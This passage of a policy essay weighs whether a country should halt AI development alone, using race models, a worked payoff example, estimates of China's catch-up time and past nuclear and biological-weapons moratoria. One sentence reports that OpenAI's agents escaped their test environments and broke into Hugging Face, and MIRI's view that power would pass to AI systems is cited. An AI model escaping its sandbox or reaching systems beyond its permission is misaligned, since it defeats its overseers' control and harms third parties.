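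*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks nobody can leave the race. It quotes Ash's argument that nuclear deterrence is a bad analogy, because a country that has held back can't build a superintelligence in retaliation after its rival has switched one on. Ash therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post shows that an agreement can be stable at much lower probabilities, but it mostly agrees with Ash about what to do when the other side is already building. In the main version of its analysis, building is then the better response at every chance of doom short of 100%.

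Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. Each of two countries chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than 0.5. If both keep to the baseline, neither gains by accelerating alone as long as c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, c must be greater than 2.4.

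If the rival has already accelerated, the country will incur c whatever it does, so the size of c does not affect its decision. In all the games Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to. Their baseline is also much less drastic than a halt, since a country that chooses it is still trying to build AGI.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters a great deal to the prospects of a treaty, but much less to a country already facing a rival that will not stop, because halting alone is the wrong response in both games. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 forum post, goes further and argues that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. That claim is too strong, because in a stag hunt pausing is the best choice if the other side pauses.

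Harmony becomes more plausible if a second project adds its own danger. The games above assume that only the winner's system matters. The philosophy teacher concedes that if the loser's system could also cause doom, stopping would be the best choice throughout the upper range of probabilities. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that risks accumulating during the race could create conditions for cooperation.

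### The original racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds safely, where e stands for enmity.

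Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is small, capability matters little and a team can gain a lot by reducing safety. If no team knows how capable anyone is, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where e is the enmity between teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

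More information can make disaster more likely. If the two bitter rivals in this example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

That formula helps explain why some people who want a treaty still oppose stopping first. If a country leads by 0.5 and e is 0.7, it can maintain a safety level of about 71%. If it halts, fails to get a treaty and resumes with a lead of 0.1, its safety level falls to about 14%. A failed halt can therefore be worse than no halt, unless researchers have used the time to make safety easier to achieve.

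Armstrong and colleagues do not let a team drop out, but their formulas show what would happen if one of two teams did. With no rival, the remaining team would choose full safety, so the team that left would be certain of a payoff of 1 − e. With e = 0.7, leaving is worth 0.3. If μ is 1 and neither team knows the capabilities, staying is worth about 0.46, so a team should stay. If μ is 0.2, staying is worth only about 0.09 because both teams neglect safety so much, and a team should leave even though the other will win. This result assumes that a careful developer can build superintelligence safely, and MIRI doubts that anyone can do so with present methods.

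### Newer models and the problem of shared risk

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the strongest formal case against holding back. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and a disaster harms both by the same amount, D, whoever causes it. Because D is part of both outcomes, it cancels out when each player compares leading with following.

Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 50% chance of being safe, and gives the whole prize to the leader. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 20, whether the damage from a disaster, D, is 100 or 1,000. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 120 when D is 100, or 1,020 when D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss. A larger D widens the region but doesn't make players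 more cautious, because they still deploy once the prize exceeds 20.

The result gets worse when a player thinks it is more careful than its rival, because it then has an extra motive to go first. This "saviour premium" equals D multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of deploying safely. With D at 1,000 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 100. People who are very afraid of a disaster may therefore be the keenest to race. Two rivals can each believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

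Tan's cancellation assumes that if the country holds back, the rival will deploy at the same time and with the same risk. That is reasonable for the last weeks of a close race, but less so for a halt begun years earlier, which might lead the rival to stop or take more care. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, since neither side would gain by going first if the loser were sure of half.

Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that pauses causes none. They divide the possibilities into four "worlds". Both countries race in Preemption and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

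Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify a pause. If two countries are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a country should pause when its rival pauses, provided that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, the catastrophe must be at least 8.9 times as bad. With a capability gap of 0.2, the threshold for pausing against a racing rival falls to 1.4 for the leader and rises to about 16 for the laggard.

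Roussel and colleagues' thresholds support slow, careful development more than they support a national halt, because a country that pauses in their model keeps developing with maximum care and may still win. In the example with the gap of 0.2, the leader wins about 62% of the time while pausing, and even a country level with its rival wins 18% of the time. If a pausing country had no chance of winning, as under a legal ban, the harm from a catastrophe would cancel out as it does in Tan's model, and Roussel and colleagues would have to conclude that racing was always better.

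### A worked example

An illustrative model makes it easier to see which beliefs should decide the matter. Its numbers are invented.

Safe success at home is worth 1, a rival's safe success is worth r, and a catastrophe is worth 0. In terms of the original racing model, r is 1 − e. If the country continues, it wins the race with probability w. Either side's AI is catastrophic with probability p. If the country halts, there is a probability s that this leads to a treaty or to safe methods, an outcome worth v. Otherwise the rival builds superintelligence alone. Halting is better if:

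s·v + (1 − s)(1 − p)r > w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − p)r

The left side is the value of halting and the right side is the value of continuing. For a leading country with w = 0.8, v = 0.9, r = 0.3 and p = 0.5, continuing is worth 0.43. A halt that is certain to achieve nothing (s = 0) is worth 0.15, because the country then benefits only if the rival succeeds safely. Halting is better when s is above about 0.37.

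The table gives the smallest s that justifies a halt for other values of p and r.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6% | 2% |

Whether a halt is rational depends most on how dangerous the technology is. At p = 0.9, a small chance of a treaty is enough to justify a halt, because the country gives up little by leaving a race that would probably end in disaster. At p = 0.1, the country's attitude to its rival makes no difference. Building superintelligence alone is then worth 0.9, the same as a treaty, so the halt has to be as likely to produce a treaty as the race is to produce a victory.

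If r = 1, the country doesn't mind who succeeds, and with p = 0.5, any s above zero justifies a halt. Few governments are that indifferent to whether their main rival succeeds, but the columns show how much a low r adds to the case for racing. Promises to share the benefits of AI would raise r, and so would better relations.

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave 10–25%. These are not exactly estimates of p, because they don't all assume that someone builds superintelligence in a race. But with r at 0.3, a halt would need an 80% chance of success if p were 10%, and a 62% chance if p were 25%. Hardly anyone could claim odds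 that high just after talks collapsed. If p were 95%, which is closer to MIRI's view, a halt would need only about a 3% chance of success.

The required s also depends on the country's position in the race. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.3, it falls from 37% to 23% if the two sides are equally likely to win, and to 9% if the country has only a one-in-five chance. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, may reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

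Some advocates of racing argue that AI has momentum, meaning each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib reply that this favours racing only for a country already far ahead. When two countries are level, extra effort gains little and the other side can match it. But they propose a truce and a joint laboratory, which require both countries to take part, and a country that halts alone still loses the race. A halt by the weaker country may also be less likely to lead to a treaty, since the leader has less reason to care whether the weaker country continues.

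The estimate of s depends on what the rival believes about p. Once the country has halted, a rival with the same payoffs can either join a treaty worth 0.9 or build alone for an expected payoff of 1 − p. It should join if it thinks p is above 10% and build if it thinks p is lower, no matter how sincere the halt is. A government with good evidence of danger can therefore raise s by sharing it. Failed talks are usually a reason to lower s, but by less if they failed over inspections than if they failed because the rival doesn't believe in the danger.

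### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that both sides are equally careful, that halting carries no military risk, and that the rival behaves the same way whether or not anyone is chasing it. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time, keeping w = 0.8 and p = 0.5 for the home country.

| Change | s needed if r = 0.3 | s needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 16% |
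| Rival less careful, with a 70% chance of catastrophe | 40% | 32% |
| Rival takes more care when alone, with a 30% chance | 32% | None |
| Military pressure during the halt cuts v to 0.7 | 51% | 27% |
| Racing brings a 10% chance of a ruinous war | 32% | 6% |

A rival's carelessness matters most to people who would otherwise tolerate its success. Someone at r = 0.3 already expects little good from the rival's victory, so has little more to lose if the rival is careless. At r = 0.8, the same carelessness doubles the s required to justify a halt. If the rival instead takes more care when nobody is chasing it, a halt at r = 0.8 is justified even with no chance of a treaty. The rival is more likely to take that care if its carelessness comes from haste than if it doesn't believe in the danger, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which is the case.

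Military risk can count for or against a halt. A rival that pulled ahead might use advanced AI, short of superintelligence, for cyberattacks or threats during the talks. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing also carries a military risk, because if superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, that state's adversaries have reason to attack its project before it is finished. A state avoids that danger only if its adversaries don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or think they can win the race themselves. But after a halt, the country that stopped might have the same reason to attack its rival's project, so halting would not eliminate the risk of war.

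The danger of concentrated power at home also changes the calculation. If a government valued a safe victory at only 0.7 because of the damage it would do to the country's own democracy, the required s in the main example would fall from 37% to 21%.

The most important omission may be the danger of a second project. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. If continuing means that both countries eventually build one, that each has an independent chance p of catastrophe, and that either could ruin everyone, then with w = 0.8 and r = 0.3, halting is now better once p exceeds about 65%, even if s is zero. This is the harmony game, and it can arise without certainty of catastrophe, provided the winner is unable or unwilling to stop the loser's project. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the contest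 will reject that assumption.

The example also treats a failed halt as permanent, but a real government could resume development. This makes a short halt less risky as long as the government keeps some of its lead. But a rival that expects development to resume has less reason to concede anything, and the resumed race would be closer. Governments also change, and Roussel and colleagues note that leaders who face an election every few years may make decisions that harm the country in the long run. Even a halt that passes the test above might therefore be abandoned during an election campaign.

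### Who would halt alone

Most prominent supporters of a pause want one that includes China. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause while an opponent attacks a unilateral one. The supporter says that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes Yudkowsky's statement that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. The researcher David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else. Katzke and Futerman similarly call the race a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt, and expect states to race only if they believe others will.

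The dialogue describes supporters' aims more accurately than it describes some of their proposals. It quotes PauseAI as wanting an international pause that China signs. But PauseAI also calls for individual countries to stop immediately, and if the talks failed, that proposal would leave a country halting alone, as would Sanders and Casar's bill. Neither PauseAI nor the two legislators present a lone halt as the final goal.

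Miotti's view that no country benefits from building superintelligence is the clearest principled reason for continuing a halt alone. MIRI similarly argues that an American victory would not last, because power would soon pass to the AI systems. In the worked example, both views amount to a very high p. MIRI is still cautious about stopping alone. It accepts a short domestic pause as leverage for a global one if the United States is confident that other powers' technology is not yet a threat, but thinks an international pause would probably be safer.

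Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who think restraint would let a rival control the future. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because, in a tight race, any party could break out and reach superintelligence first. Ash agrees that nobody can leave the race.

AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.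 Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply if it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

The argument against halting while rivals continue is stronger for a company than for a country. When one American company stops, its customers and staff can move to another American company within weeks. A government can stop all of them at once, and it can offer its halt in exchange for concessions from a foreign government. But it still has no power over foreign developers, so this difference doesn't settle whether the country should stop.

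### Reasons that do not depend on the rival

A government deciding whether to maintain its halt could ask if it would do so even knowing that the rival would never stop. Some of its reasons for halting would still apply in that case.

A country that halts while its rivals continue mainly avoids the risk from its own systems, to the extent that those systems add to the total danger. They do if a losing project could still cause a catastrophe, if competition makes the rival more reckless, or if the rival copies or steals what the country builds. The country would also avoid accidents and misuse from its own models on the way to superintelligence, and the danger of giving a few of its own officials or executives unmatched power. Some people would add that it is morally wrong for a government to build something it thinks may kill everyone, even if another government will. The models above leave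 out this reason because they include only outcomes.

Other reasons for a national halt depend on what the rival does. If a capable rival keeps working on superintelligence, the halt cannot prevent it worldwide or preserve the balance of power. The halt gives researchers more time to solve alignment only until the rival finishes, and their work helps only if the rival uses it. A government that justified its halt to the public mainly on these grounds would find it hard to defend after the talks failed.

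A country can set an example by halting first. This shows a suspicious rival that the country means what it says, which is useful in a stag hunt, where each side mainly needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. The country can halt before the rival has agreed to anything, but the example helps only if the rival eventually responds, and each year without a response makes one less likely. The halt may also give the rival what it wanted without a concession in return, and so weaken the country's position in the talks.

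The United States had both kinds of reason when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. The example it set had mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The American renunciation lasted anyway, because officials thought the weapons had little military use and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government could keep to an AI halt in the same way if it thought superintelligence would be as useless to its owner as biological weapons seemed in 1969. But if it thought a rival might control a superintelligence, it could not count on nuclear weapons to deter that rival, and would be relying on the rival to stop before the government's own lead ran out.

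## How long a country can keep a halt that rivals do not match

A government that keeps its halt after treaty talks fail faces two limits. The first is catch-up time, or how long its rival needs to reach the level at which the country stopped. After that, the country has no lead to protect and little to bargain with. The second is political endurance, or how long the government can keep the halt in force despite pressure from companies, the military and the next election. For the United States, catch-up time is probably between six months and a little over a year. Political endurance is harder to estimate but, judging by past cases, could be about as short.

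### The American lead in late 2026

How quickly rivals could catch up depends first on how far behind they are. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was six months behind, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a gap of about seven months. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

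Newer estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese model in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). In October, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months (Freedom Frequency, *America and China*). Ahmed (2026) also puts the upper end at nine months (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

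The most recent comparison of Chinese and American models comes from a reader's reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, exactly six months after GPT-5.5 Pro became the first model to pass that score. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for a month or so without risking the lead. That seems right, but a halt meant to outlast failed treaty talks would have to be much longer.

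Some sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Futurism quotes a Stanford University finding that the best American model led rankings of answer quality by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with a lead of six or seven months, because gaining a few per cent on a test can take months of work.

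The lead also varies by field. British and American government testers examined an earlier Kimi model in July and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether a model that is told of a software flaw can write a complete attack exploiting it. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A government worried mainly about cyberattacks might therefore be able to keep its halt longer than the general figures suggest.

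Most of these comparisons use released models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter.

### From lead to catch-up time

If a country stops completely, the time its rival needs to catch up is the lead divided by the rival's pace relative to the leader's pace before it stopped. A seven-month lead lasts seven months if the rival matches the leader's earlier pace, and 14 months if it moves half as fast.

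A rival that catches up with the leader still has to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take from the current frontier. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader would have needed another 24 months. The rival, starting seven months behind, then has 31 months of progress to make. The table shows how long that takes at different speeds, and how much later superintelligence arrives than without the halt.

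| Rival's pace | Draws level after | Builds superintelligence after | Delay from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 7 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 9 months | 41 months | 17 months |
| Half | 14 months | 62 months | 38 months |
| Same until level, then half | 7 months | 55 months | 31 months |

If the rival keeps up the leader's pace, the halt delays superintelligence by exactly the length of the lead, however far away superintelligence is. If the rival is slower, the delay can be several times the lead. In the last row, the country loses its lead within seven months, but superintelligence is delayed by more than two and a half years. A government that halted to protect its military position would consider that a failure, while one that halted to give researchers time to solve alignment might consider it a success, provided the rival used their work.

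Chinese companies have roughly kept pace with American ones since 2023, or the gap would have kept growing, but they have done so while following them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack thinks that having 3.5 times as much might make research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies' models are equally capable. On that estimate, a Chinese company with nobody to follow would move at about 53% of the American pace and would need 13 months to close a seven-month gap during a US halt.

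That estimate is rough, and several things could make the rival faster. China could pool its computing power in one project. American chipmakers that lost domestic customers to the halt would press for permission to sell more chips abroad. The rival could also steal a model. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by copying models or secrets, and American companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state. A halt wouldn't remove this danger, because the most advanced models would still be on the companies' servers.

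AI may also speed up its own development. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. If Chinese models help researchers as much once they reach the same level, the rival could speed up just as it catches up, and the half-speed rows in the table would be too optimistic.

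### Would rivals slow down without American models?

The case for expecting a slower rival rests largely on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, but copying alone rarely takes a model far beyond the one it copies.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into those it has developed itself, with its own chips, researchers and data, and those it has derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and help from American models as well as distillation. They give distillation particular attention because it plausibly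 matters a lot and because American companies could do something about it.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. One unnamed official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. *America First*, a newsletter essay, hopes that a slower American frontier might therefore slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model depends on American ones. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for that dependence.

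Kimi K3's cyber results may be slight evidence for the same view. The Chinese model was far behind in hacking, a field where American companies restrict what their public models will do, which leaves rivals less to copy. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have put less effort into hacking.

There is also good evidence that Chinese developers have ability of their own. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have pioneered techniques that American ones then adopted. Chinese companies have also learned to get more out of limited computing power. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also reports that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute.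 Some of that efficiency may itself come from distillation, so the effects of distillation and independent ability are hard to separate.

The evidence fits a rival that would slow down without American models but would not stop. Most halt plans stop new training but leave existing models on sale, so a Chinese company could keep distilling them throughout the halt. Distilling would help the company until it matched the best model on sale, and much less after that, as the last row of the table shows. A government that wanted the slowdown to start sooner would have to restrict access to existing models, and its companies would then lose revenue that they could have kept under the halt alone.

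In the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands, a scholar there, is fairly optimistic about slowing down, but thinks Washington also needs to make a serious effort to ensure that China shows similar restraint. His position is notable given the institute's warning against a moratorium in one country. But his argument offers only limited support for a complete halt, because a slowdown lets some research continue.

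### Why a fixed compute threshold weakens

A halt also becomes less effective at home if nobody lowers its compute threshold. Finke goes further and argues that a cap like MIRI's 10^24 FLOP does not pause AI development at all, even when it is below the amount of compute companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms still improve the models.

MIRI assumes that efficiency triples each year, based on data that end in 2023. At that rate, a run at the cap would achieve as much after three years as a run 27 times larger does today. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both would be illegal under the cap, but developers could legally train equivalent models about 15 and 18 months later, respectively.

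Newer estimates of the rate differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives higher estimates than earlier work but is broadly consistent with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains between 2012 and 2023 appear only in very large training runs. For small models, it could account for an improvement of less than 100 times over those 11 years, or about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow only about 3.5 times as much effective training after three years. Models just under a 10^24 cap are much larger than those in the paper's small-scale experiments, so the figure for a halt probably lies between 3.5 and 27.

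To keep the limit equally strict at the threefold rate, a regulator would have to divide it by three every year. After three years the cap would be about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could do that much computation in 27 days at full speed. After a little over four years the cap would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level below which developers would not have to report training runs. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

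A country that halts alone can ban research into more efficient training only at home, whereas treaty members could ban it everywhere they had authority. Companies in the lone country could still read what foreign researchers publish. A training cap also does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions, and developers can often get better answers by letting a model work for longer.

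A weakening cap has one advantage for the government. Companies can keep improving their models within the law, so the rival takes longer to catch up and the companies have less reason to fight the halt. But the halt lasts longer partly because it prevents less AI progress. A government that leaves the cap unchanged for five years may still call the policy a halt after it has become a slowdown.

### How long governments have kept unmatched restraints

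Governments have stopped military activities several times without a treaty in force. The cases below show how long such restraint has lasted and how much it depended on the main rival.

| Halt | What the main rival did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests, March–September 1958 | Kept testing | 6 months |
| American, British and Soviet nuclear tests, November 1958–September 1961 | Each side stopped, without a treaty | 34 months |
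| Soviet nuclear tests, August 1985–February 1987 | Kept testing | Nearly 19 months |
| American nuclear tests, from September 1992 | Had already stopped | 33 years by late 2025 |
| American biological weapons, from November 1969 | Secretly expanded its programme | More than 50 years |

The Soviet Union halted nuclear testing in 1958 just after finishing a series of tests, so it gave up little at first. The United States then carried out a large series of its own, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. An AI company could similarly announce a pause on the day it finished training a new model.

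The joint moratorium that followed lasted much longer, even though its legal basis was weak. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it did not test for another 20 months. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium during the Berlin crisis, with a test on 1 September 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests by early November. It had clearly prepared in advance. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a full series of atmospheric tests until the following April. President Kennedy said afterwards that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

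The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985–87 is the closest parallel to a national AI halt that a rival refuses to match. Mikhail Gorbachev announced it for five months and extended it several times in the hope that the United States would join. He let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site to show that each side could check on the other. The Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, and carried out more than 20 during the halt. Gorbachev warned in December 1986 that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February. Talks on limiting tests began that November, so the halt may have achieved something, though only after it had ended.

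Gorbachev faced neither a competitive election nor companies losing money because of the halt, and it still lasted less than 19 months. An elected government should be cautious about assuming it could hold out longer.

The American moratorium on nuclear testing, which began in 1992, shows that restraint is more durable when the main rival has also stopped and the country gives up little by stopping. Congress imposed the moratorium for nine months, and President Clinton kept extending it even though China continued testing until 1996. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force, but presidents of both parties have kept the moratorium. Russia, the main rival, had stopped testing first. The United States had also carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that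 stop short of a nuclear explosion.

The future of the US moratorium on nuclear test explosions is now less certain. Even a restraint that has few drawbacks is hard to defend once leaders believe a rival is cheating. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in 2020.

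The United States did not restart the biological weapons programme it had renounced, despite a worse breach by the Soviet Union. It had publicly voiced suspicion of a Soviet violation by 1980, after an anthrax outbreak near a military site in Sverdlovsk, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued. The American programme had been small, secret and run by the government, so few people outside it had a reason to campaign for its return.

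### Why an AI halt would be harder to sustain

The two restraints that lasted for decades covered things of little further value to the country that gave them up, but a country that halted AI development would be giving up something of great further value. American private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures quoted by Futurism. Companies could still sell their existing models during a halt, but much of that money was invested in the expectation of better ones. Investors would lose some of it as soon as they believed the halt would last, and they would start lobbying against it then, long before the rival caught up.

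The halt could also push researchers abroad. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers work in the United States for the computing power, talented colleagues and higher salaries. A ban on large training runs would remove much of their reason to stay, and those who returned to China would help it catch up sooner.

A halt on nuclear tests also left each side's existing weapons in place, so a country that stopped testing could still deter an attack. A country that stopped developing AI would keep its existing models, but they might be a poor defence against much more capable ones. Other governments usually know within hours that a halt on nuclear tests has ended, because a test shakes the ground, but a company can train an AI model for months without any outsider knowing how capable it is.

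Public opinion is more favourable. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Finke thinks public support for limits on AI is plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that there is little data for most other countries. However, people who support waiting until AI is safe may not support waiting while China continues, and opponents of a lone halt would campaign on that difference.

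Accidents could strengthen public support for a halt. Parrack describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its agents. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, then called for slower development at the frontier. If company leaders kept to that position, the industry would be divided and a government could resist it more easily. But they asked for a slower pace, and a legal ban on training would hurt them much more.

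A change of government is the most predictable threat. President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report their largest training runs, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A halt passed by Congress would be safer, because repeal needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. But a new president could weaken it without repeal by appointing regulators who granted exemptions or didn't lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient. The House is elected every two years, so even a seven-month halt might overlap with a campaign.

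Together, these pressures suggest that a government should plan for an unmatched halt to last between one and two years, and not count on longer. This estimate is based on very few cases, and a serious accident could make a halt last much longer. The estimate is close to the 13 months that a rival might need to catch up at about half speed. This may not be a coincidence, because news that a rival has caught up is the kind of event that ends political support. DeepSeek caused turmoil in the stock market merely by coming close to OpenAI on some benchmarks.

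Political support could collapse before the rival has caught up. Opponents could cite China Daily's figure of 3% to say the lead was almost gone on the first day of a halt, while the cyber tests would show American models far ahead. A government would be in a stronger position if it chose how to measure the lead before the halt began and published the result every few months. CAISI could do this with its existing tests, since it already estimates how far behind Chinese models are.

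## National halts that depend on what other countries do

If a country can sustain a halt alone for only a year or two, its legislators may prefer a law that ties the halt to what rivals do. Such a law can take several forms, and the choice affects how long the country might have to halt alone and how a rival is likely to respond.

### Three designs

An unconditional halt begins on the date its law sets and stays in force until the legislature repeals it, whatever other countries do. The Sanders–Casar ban would work this way.

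Under a conditional-start halt, the legislature passes the law now, but developers must stop only once named countries make a specified commitment. MIRI's staged plan has much the same effect.

A matching-deadline halt begins at once and lapses on a fixed date unless named countries have adopted equivalent halts by then. A halt with a sunset clause also lapses on a fixed date, unless the country's own legislature votes to continue it.

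| Failure | Unconditional halt | Conditional-start halt | Matching-deadline halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks never start | Country halts alone until repeal | No halt begins | Country halts alone until the deadline, then may resume |
| Talks stall | Country halts alone until repeal | No halt begins | Halt lapses at the deadline, even if a deal is close |
| A necessary country refuses to join | Halt continues alongside the members' | Halt begins only if the law did not name the holdout | Halt lapses if the law named the holdout |
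| An agreement collapses | Halt continues | Halt continues unless the law has a further condition | Halt continues unless the law has a further condition |

As the last row shows, a start condition or a deadline has no further effect once rivals have met it, so a country with either kind of law could still end up halting alone after a treaty broke down. To avoid this, the law also needs a continuing condition. President Kennedy gave a simple one in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not.

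Both conditional designs depend on what counts as a matching halt by other countries. A country that accepts a foreign leader's speech as evidence may stop its own developers without getting a halt in return, while one that insists on inspected data centres may wait for years. The law must name the countries, define an equivalent halt and specify who certifies it.

### The case for moving first

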